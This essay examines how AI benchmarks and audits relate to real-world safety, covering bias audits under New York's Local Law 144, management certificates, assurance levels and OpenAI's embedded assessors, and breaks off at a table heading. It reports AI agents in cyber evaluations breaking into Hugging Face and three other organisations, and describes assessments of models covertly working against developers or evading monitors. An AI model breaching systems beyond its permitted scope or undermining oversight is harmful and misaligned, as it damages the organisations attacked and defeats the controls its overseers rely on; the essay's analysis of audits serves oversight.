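Cybersecurity tests have better predicted what models can do outside the test. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were improving on its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend, though practice targets may be easier than real ones.

Some AI models can evidently hack real systems as well as practice targets. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

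These incidents do not show how often a model with a given score would succeed against a real target. They became public because the agents got in, and failed attempts would probably have attracted less attention. They also all began in evaluations, where the agents had resources and instructions that an ordinary user might not give them.

Still, the gap being smaller here than in medicine or software development has a plausible explanation. The agents did not rely on a user who might leave out a symptom, and they did not need a maintainer to approve the result. Real computer systems also respond to attacks much as realistic practice systems do. An evaluator who assumed that cyber scores overstate real performance as much as medical exam scores do would have underestimated the danger.

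## What does an AI audit certify?

Benchmarks and trials measure what a model can do. Whether an AI system harms anyone also depends on how the company runs it, including whether engineers test each update and whether anybody reads the complaints. An AI audit can cover the company as well as the model. But a customer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell which of several different claims the auditor checked.

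### From a document to a result

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A written policy says that a filter must send every message about an overdose to a human pharmacist, and that engineers must test the filter before each update. An auditor could certify any of four claims about this invented chatbot:

| Claim | What the auditor examines | Premise needed to reach the next claim |
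|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The document | Staff follow it even when they are busy |
| Staff followed it | Test records for a sample of updates | The tests catch the faults that matter |
| Its controls work | How the filter handles new messages about overdoses | The controls cover every serious way the chatbot could hurt someone, and customers write much as the auditor did |
| The system is safe in use | What happened to customers | |

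Doubts about the premises add up. Suppose a reader has seen only the document, and gives each of the three premises an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. All three are then true with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. This is the chance that the policy is a good reason to think the chatbot is safe. The chance that the chatbot is safe is a separate figure, because it may be safe for other reasons.

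Even a direct test of the filter leaves some doubt. If an auditor sends n messages and the filter catches them all, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A filter that catches all 300 of an auditor's test messages about overdoses could still miss 1% of such messages. If customers send 20,000 of them a year, a 1% miss rate would mean 200 missed messages, and more if customers write less clearly than the auditor.

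An auditor can start with outcomes instead of documents. Tracking what happened to a large sample of customers would teach an auditor more about safety than reading every company policy. New York City took this approach when it regulated hiring software, although it measures only one outcome.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of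 an algorithm.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case.

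A tool can do well on this measure without any skill at choosing employees. Suppose a program ignores the applications and selects each person with a probability of 35%. In the long run it selects 35% of every group, so its impact ratios approach 1. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance differences bring the lower group's ratio down to about 0.95 on average, which still looks excellent. With only 50 of each, the same program would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 40% of the time, and would then look biased even though it treats both groups alike.

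The law's defenders could reasonably reply that it was never meant to measure skill, since employers have their own reasons to want good staff, while rejected applicants can't discover bias by themselves. But the impact ratio is also an incomplete measure of bias. For example, a tool might screen 100 men and 100 women, with 40 qualified people in each group. If it selects the 40 qualified men and 40 women at random, about 16 of those women will be qualified. Both groups have a selection rate of 40%, so the impact ratio is 1, even though the tool rejects about 60% of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

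A good ratio therefore certifies only that the tool selected different groups at similar rates in one set of data. To conclude that the tool treats an employer's own applicants fairly, a reader must also assume that equally qualified people had equal chances and that the data resemble those applicants. The city's rules sometimes let employers rely on other companies' data, for instance when an employer has never used the tool.

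### Why so few employers published an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such software, has some but considers it exempt, or has ignored the law. They call this "null compliance".

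Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. Even if every ratio is accurate, this is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are even-handed, because employers with poor results had good reasons to decide that their tool was exempt, or to stop using it. Suppose 100 employers had tools, 60 of them with ratios above 0.8, and the only employers to publish were 20 of those 60. The public would see 20 good results and no bad ones.

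The New York State Comptroller later audited how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in the December 2025 audit, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its compliance reviews were. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. The staff faced much the same uncertainty as the students, so these instances may not all be violations.

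According to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers who disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so the department could not rely on their complaints to find these violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

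### Certificates for managing AI

Companies can get a general certificate for their use of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It belongs to the same family as the ISO quality certificates that managers in Boiral's interviews prepared for like an exam. The standard requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

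A certification firm reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. Its certificate is evidence that a policy exists and that staff followed it where the auditor looked. It is weaker evidence that the controls work, because the organisation chooses its own objectives and measures its own progress. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a medical chatbot, for example. The certificate also covers only a stated scope, which can be a single product or department.

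ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems by specifying what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must allow for an audit. This should make it harder to sell certificates based on hurried audits by people with no knowledge of machine learning. But the auditor still examines the management system, not the product, and the client normally still pays the certifier.

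Taking such a certificate as evidence of a good product means assuming that good management leads to good AI systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, acknowledge making the same assumption. They designed an assessment that covers both how people built a system and the results it produces. It includes interview questions for people ranging from executives to those the system affects, and a grid for grading the organisation's practices against best practice. They tried it on two systems, one that tags business documents for a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts.

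The trials turned up specific problems in both systems, and the experts generally thought the method was sound. Kim and colleagues did not test whether organisations with better processes have better systems. They say that would take long studies across many fields. They examine both processes and systems because a company with excellent procedures can still build a poor product, and a company whose product performs well today might not notice if it got worse.

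### When every part passes

Suppose the pharmacy's filter catches every message about an overdose, and the pharmacist gives correct answers to ten people an hour. An auditor who tested the filter and the pharmacist separately would pass both, but the system would be unsafe on a winter evening when 25 flagged messages arrive every hour. After four hours, 60 people would be waiting, and a new arrival would wait six hours for advice about an overdose.

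Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, studied what they call system integration audits, which try to catch this kind of failure. Aircraft makers have used them since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to integration failures: Boeing updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training for the errors it could cause. In aviation, independent auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system for faults. An earlier study that Davis and colleagues cite found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system.

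One review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about AI audits in which integration was central. Of these, 38 (65.5%) proposed or theorised about an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The proposals covered more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations and mobile apps. Healthcare was the most common field, at 34.5% of the 58 documents.

A high share of proposals is normal for a young field, and 29.3% of the documents dated from 2024, the last year covered. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses two years of rapid growth in AI agents and audits of them. It also relied on published literature, so it would miss similar checks that companies may run privately. Still, someone who wanted to commission such an audit at the end of 2024 would have found many designs but relatively few accounts of how well they had worked.

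### What the new laws require

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management, technical documents and system against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

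These duties also take effect later than originally planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the second for AI built into regulated products. The Act's requirements include accuracy and robustness, so a declaration covers more than paperwork. But a buyer has to trust the seller's own test to accept the declaration as evidence that the controls work, much as German supervisors trusted banks' estimates of their own risk. Davis and colleagues also complain that the Act gives little guidance on how to carry out the audits it does call for, such as who should take part and what qualities to assess.

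American states have moved towards outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026, requires annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 proposed in 2025 that the state approve private organisations to assess AI, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with a way to report their misconduct. Rules about auditors can make a finding more trustworthy, but its meaning depends on the standard the auditor applies. If an auditor checks a developer against its own safety policy, a clean report means that staff followed the policy, which would be easier with a vague policy than with a strict one.

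The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It shows only that the companies have announced a policy, though a later audit could show whether they followed it.

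### How much can the auditor see?

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
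|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of several systems, training logs, decision records and staff, for months | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
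| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and the right to examine anything, for years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

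Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion: in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but the auditor has accepted most of what the company said about itself. A typical AAL-2 conclusion is that the auditor repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At this level the auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one the public gets, which was the point in dispute over Meta's Llama 4 scores.

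The assurance levels describe how sure the auditor is, while the four claims about the pharmacy describe what the auditor is sure of. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company has a policy, even if the policy is useless, while an AAL-1 audit might offer tentative evidence that an important safeguard works. Readers need to know both the level and the claim, because they could easily mistake a level printed on its own for a measure of safety.

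Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this danger. They want reports to state their scope and reasoning, and findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part, such as a model without its surrounding software, and draws a conclusion about the whole. AAL-1 rules out only some of these errors.

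In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. The higher levels also require more independence. AAL-1 requires the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest, AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the developer pay. In the audits available now, developers can therefore still pay their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

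The people proposing these audits also have an interest in them. The lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Several co-authors work for groups that evaluate AI models and could gain work from a larger market. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI endorsed the bill that became SB 315. These people also know better than most what a developer can hide from an auditor, so their interest is a reason to check the proposal rather than dismiss it.

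### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release, through the same kind of interface that customers use. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has also given some testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the models' written reasoning. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers also use new models internally long before release, and the risk then depends partly on their own monitoring.

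In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings.

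On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and some assessors have published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
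| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, including what its own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

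OpenAI says assessors receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

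The critics mostly object to how much OpenAI controls. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the same programme that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees often know about problems that an outsider would not think to look for. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

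Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He had been the technical contact for outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such investigations work, though he may also have a grievance about being fired. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, and discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI. It adds that the earlier investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

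Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with the critics about the access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can likewise report that OpenAI declined to confirm something it learned from talking to employees, but it cannot publish the information itself unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

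Mowshowitz thinks it's good that credible groups are doing valuable work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily, but he thinks the terms clearly fall short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. He is less sure about Goodfire's role, which looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

The assessors are trying to verify harder claims than most other AI auditors do. Transluce and METR will examine whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work, which a management certificate barely covers. Apollo will check, among other statements, the claim that models have not tried to undermine control during internal use, which concerns what happened in practice. A reader would have to assume that the models, records and people OpenAI made available are representative to accept a good result as evidence about the whole company.

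Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the terms bar it from publishing results about such models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. So the public could read a favourable report about the released models even if Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased one.

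## What keeps a measure tied to the competence?

A benchmark score can mislead because the model was trained on the questions, because its developer published the best of many results, or because the test leaves out something that matters. An audit opinion can mislead because the company chose a lenient auditor. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others in place. For example, secret questions would have made it harder for the school to coach welders from past papers, but the exam still would not have required anyone to weld.

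### Hidden questions, and how they leak

The simplest defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret. If a developer lets others download its model, an evaluator can run it on a computer without an internet connection, and nobody else sees the questions. But most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. That is why ARC Prize calls some of its games "semi-private". The public cannot download them, but a company whose model plays them could record them, and the evaluator has to trust it not to.

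Secrecy also wears out without anyone copying a question, because every score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random answer sheets. Each gets about 500 right, give or take 16. This person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, so that nearly all of them are now slightly better than chance, and lets the sheets vote on each question. With k sheets and n questions, the expected score of the combined sheet is about

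Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. For 100 sheets this gives 60%, and for 400 sheets 69%, although the same person would still score 50% on new questions. Developers do not submit random answers, but one that tries many versions of a model on a hidden test and keeps the best is doing something similar in a milder form.

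An evaluator can slow the leak by limiting submissions or adding questions. With 10,000 questions, 100 random answer sheets would reach only 53%. Replacing the questions works better. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra cites, records when each programming problem appeared, so an evaluator can use only problems newer than the model's training data.

According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), updating a benchmark by hand probably produces better questions but takes time and money, while researchers have doubts about the quality of questions that language models write. A new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, so to compare scores across years, the evaluator has to carry some questions over, and those are the most likely to have leaked. If the benchmark is hidden, outsiders can't check it for faulty tests the way they could with SWE-bench,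 so they have to trust whoever keeps it.

### A second test that nobody prepares for

Texas schools had little reason to prepare for the national test, so it showed how much of the rise in state scores was specific to the state test. An AI evaluator could hold back a second set of questions, written by the same procedure as the first, and test models on it after their release. This would detect cramming and leaked answers. It would also expose some of the luck in a score chosen as the best of many, since luck on one set does not carry over to another.

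A model may score lower on the second set because that set is harder, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were, so a lower score does not prove that the first score was inflated. It is more suspicious if one model's score falls much further than the rest. But with 500 questions in each set and scores near 75%, the drop for a single model has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so an extra drop of less than five points could easily be chance.

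The second test also stops working if it becomes popular, because once customers use it to compare models, developers will prepare for it too. The evaluator could avoid this by publishing only the average drop across all models, but then customers could not tell which models to distrust.

### Publishing every answer

Leaderboards usually publish one total per model and throw away the individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should release every question, the model's answer, the test conditions and the mark. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

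With such data, anyone can calculate how well a question discriminates, meaning how strongly models' marks on it correlate with their marks on all the other questions. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, the correlation is negative, and the answer key may be wrong. The researchers compared MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, whose makers had experts review the questions. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro's questions discriminated badly, but some still did.

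Individual answers can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One part of bAbI, an older benchmark, was meant to test simple deduction. A question might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and then ask what Emily is afraid of. When researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, questions with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some models apparently tended to give certain animals as answers, which would earn them marks without any deduction.

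This method compares each question with the rest of the same benchmark, so if some models have memorised the entire set, every question will seem to separate strong models from weak ones. It also cannot show that the benchmark leaves a skill untested.

If evaluators publish their questions, the next generation of models can train on them. The researchers suggest that evaluators wait for a fixed period before releasing the questions, or give access only to verified researchers. They add that developers can more easily remove questions from their training data when the questions are known, although a developer that wants a high score has little reason to. Each evaluator should have only a modest amount of extra work, because the answers already exist and mainly need converting and checking, but somebody still has to maintain the shared archive.

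### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra proposes that coding benchmarks follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

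The second score can change a decision. Consider two invented models on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks and left 418 others:

| Model | Other tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved | Score on all 500 | Score on the 418 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 373 | 31 | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| B | 395 | 0 | 79.0% | 94.5% |

Model A leads on the full benchmark only because it passed tests that a sound solution would often fail. A buyer who saw both scores would probably prefer B.

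Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. The company gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

An audit trail takes fairly little extra work, since much of it records what a careful benchmark maker has already done. But the publisher usually writes it, and can describe a hurried review as a thorough one. Buyers also may not read it. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a seller's slides and reorganises a team around the model. A director who never opened the leaderboard may not open its audit trail either, though a rival or a journalist might.

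### Checking scores against what happened later

A clean benchmark can still fail to predict anything useful. Someone has to compare its scores with later results to find out, as IIHS did with crash ratings and driver deaths. For a coding benchmark, those results might be how often reviewers accept a model's changes, or how often a company has to undo them within six months.

The developer may have replaced the model by the end of those six months, but the comparison is still worth making because it shows how far to trust the benchmark's scores for the next model. A larger problem is that there are few models to compare. If a study of 12 models found a correlation of 0.5 between scores and later results, the 95% interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the benchmark might predict later results very well or not at all.

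Companies mostly try models with high benchmark scores. This narrows the range of scores and weakens their correlation with performance on the job, even if the benchmark is good. Companies may also give the best model the hardest work, which would make it look worse than it is. A researcher could avoid both problems by assigning tasks to models at random, but only in a company willing to use some models it considers inferior.

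### Who hires the auditor?

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. According to the news organisation CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. The state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they need to be careful if they want the companies to let them back in.

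The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that independent appointment and payment make auditors more honest, although it also introduced repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation's Caroline Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed that idea.

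Fees are only part of what an auditor gets from a developer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack took about $400,000 worth of AI model usage, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model came from the same family as the models involved in the attack. A common pool for paying auditors would have to cover such costs, and it still could not buy access that a developer refuses to give.

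### A second auditor

In Gujarat, engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. Checks like these work by making it risky to cut corners. Let s be what an auditor saves by doing so, q the chance that someone repeats the audit, d the chance that the repeat exposes the problem, and F the penalty. Cutting corners then costs more than it saves if

q·d·F > s.

If an auditor could save $200,000 by skipping work, and a second auditor repeated one audit in five and always found the problem, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million to deter this. Actual penalties may be smaller. Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000.

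An AI system is harder to re-examine than a chimney because its developer may change it between audits. The developer would have to preserve the version that the first auditor saw, along with the records. Honest auditors will also disagree by chance, since even a careful one can test a faulty filter and find no failures.

A second auditor may repeat the first one's mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, later wrote that the output of their AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. Another team that used the same agents could easily miss the same things. In an open letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. This would take the companies more time, but the groups could check one another.

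### Licences, lawsuits and track records

Licensing can exclude auditors who lack the skill or independence to do the work. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in 2026, requires a state agency to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a commission to set standards and procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration.

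A state can check an auditor's qualifications in advance, but it usually discovers leniency only afterwards. It may also hesitate to act against a lenient auditor if few firms can do the work. Scholl points out that governments have spared large accounting firms because they did not want to be left with even fewer of them.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, could fall on the auditor, the developer or both. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using it to make developers cooperate. Developers that follow a licensed private regulator's rules would gain a "safe harbor", or protection from some lawsuits, which the regulator could revoke if they broke the rules. The government would periodically audit the regulators and decide whether to renew their licences.

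Protection from lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it also makes a certificate valuable even if no customer believes it. If the protection saves a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer can afford to pay a great deal for the certificate and would prefer to get it from whichever regulator demands the least. Fewer lawsuits would also give courts fewer chances to discover that an audit was wrong.

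A public record of past opinions would help people tell good auditors from bad ones. Suppose an auditor has issued 20 opinions, each giving a company no more than a 5% chance of a serious incident within a year. About one incident would be normal. If the opinions were sound and the incidents independent, the chance of four or more would be at most 1.6%, so an auditor with that many would have been very unlucky or too optimistic. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so 20 opinions could take years to collect. One fault could also cause incidents at several companies at once, in which case the incidents wouldn't be independent. This check also requires auditors to make claims specific enough to be wrong, and companies to report their incidents.

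### Would a market of verifiers work?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a larger role for private auditors. Under the plan in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), governments would require AI companies to buy the services of a private regulator. These regulators would compete for clients, and governments could authorise them to collect fines. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which the government would set standards for outcomes and licensed verifiers would compete to check AI systems against them. Companies would join to gain trust and legal clarity.

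Fathom's case for such a market is that AI changes too fast and is too complicated for most government regulators, while companies don't have enough reason to protect the public on their own. Competing verifiers could develop better tests and try different methods. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, has also argued that verifiers could separate the technical facts about a system from the political decision about what to do with it.

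Scholl expects the verifiers to become lenient instead. He argues that AI companies would shop for them as banks shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. An agency that refused to go along lost business immediately, while any penalty for going along was years away. The AI companies' customers might not object, because much of any harm would fall on people outside the deal. Verifiers would then compete on speed and price and do the minimum the government required.

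*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier statement of the proposal, argues that private regulators would not compete on quality because, to keep its licence, each would have to show that its methods achieve the outcomes set by the government.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a government can observe those outcomes. It probably can for frequent harms, such as wrong answers to medical questions, but this is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a lenient verifier's clients each have a 2% chance. If each verifier has five clients, the strict one has a 61% chance of a decade without a disaster, and the lenient one has a 36% chance. After ten years without a disaster, the government would have learned little about which verifier was stricter. It could judge them by more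 frequent events, such as near misses, but those are proxies too, and a verifier might learn to avoid recording them.

Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to produce better tests, but that seems too strong. Auditors in Gujarat could not win clients by being lenient but could still earn more by being accurate. A state could similarly plant known faults in a model and pay verifiers more for finding them. The weakness is that planted faults might be easier to find than real ones.

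### What California recommends

In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that would answer some of Scholl's objections. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). Hadfield was one of the four expert advisers.

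The state could revoke the licences of verifiers who lacked expertise or independence. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would help regulators compare auditors' opinions with what happened next. On Scholl's main point, however, the state would only "consider" assigning evaluations to auditors. Until the state assigns them, developers could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier, though unredacted findings would make leniency easier to notice. If the state did assign auditors, officials could send a hostile one to a company they disliked, but drawing at random from the qualified verifiers would reduce that risk.

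None of this has legal force unless the legislature acts. Strict rules could also serve the companies they govern. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed outside assessment system might protect AI companies more than people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the centre's September paper raises the dangers of capture, in which an industry gains influence over its overseers, and of "regulatory moats", rules that keep new competitors out. A start-up might not be able to afford even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, while OpenAI would hardly notice the cost.

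The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. California's recommendations have the same limit, although some of their authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. Miranda Bogen, a co-author of the centre's paper, says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. Her colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

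### Buying a coding agent

Buyers cannot wait for these reforms, but they can run a small test. For example, a software company might be considering an AI agent that fixes bugs. The seller offers a benchmark score of 85% and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| Document | What it supports | What to ask the seller |
|---|---|---|
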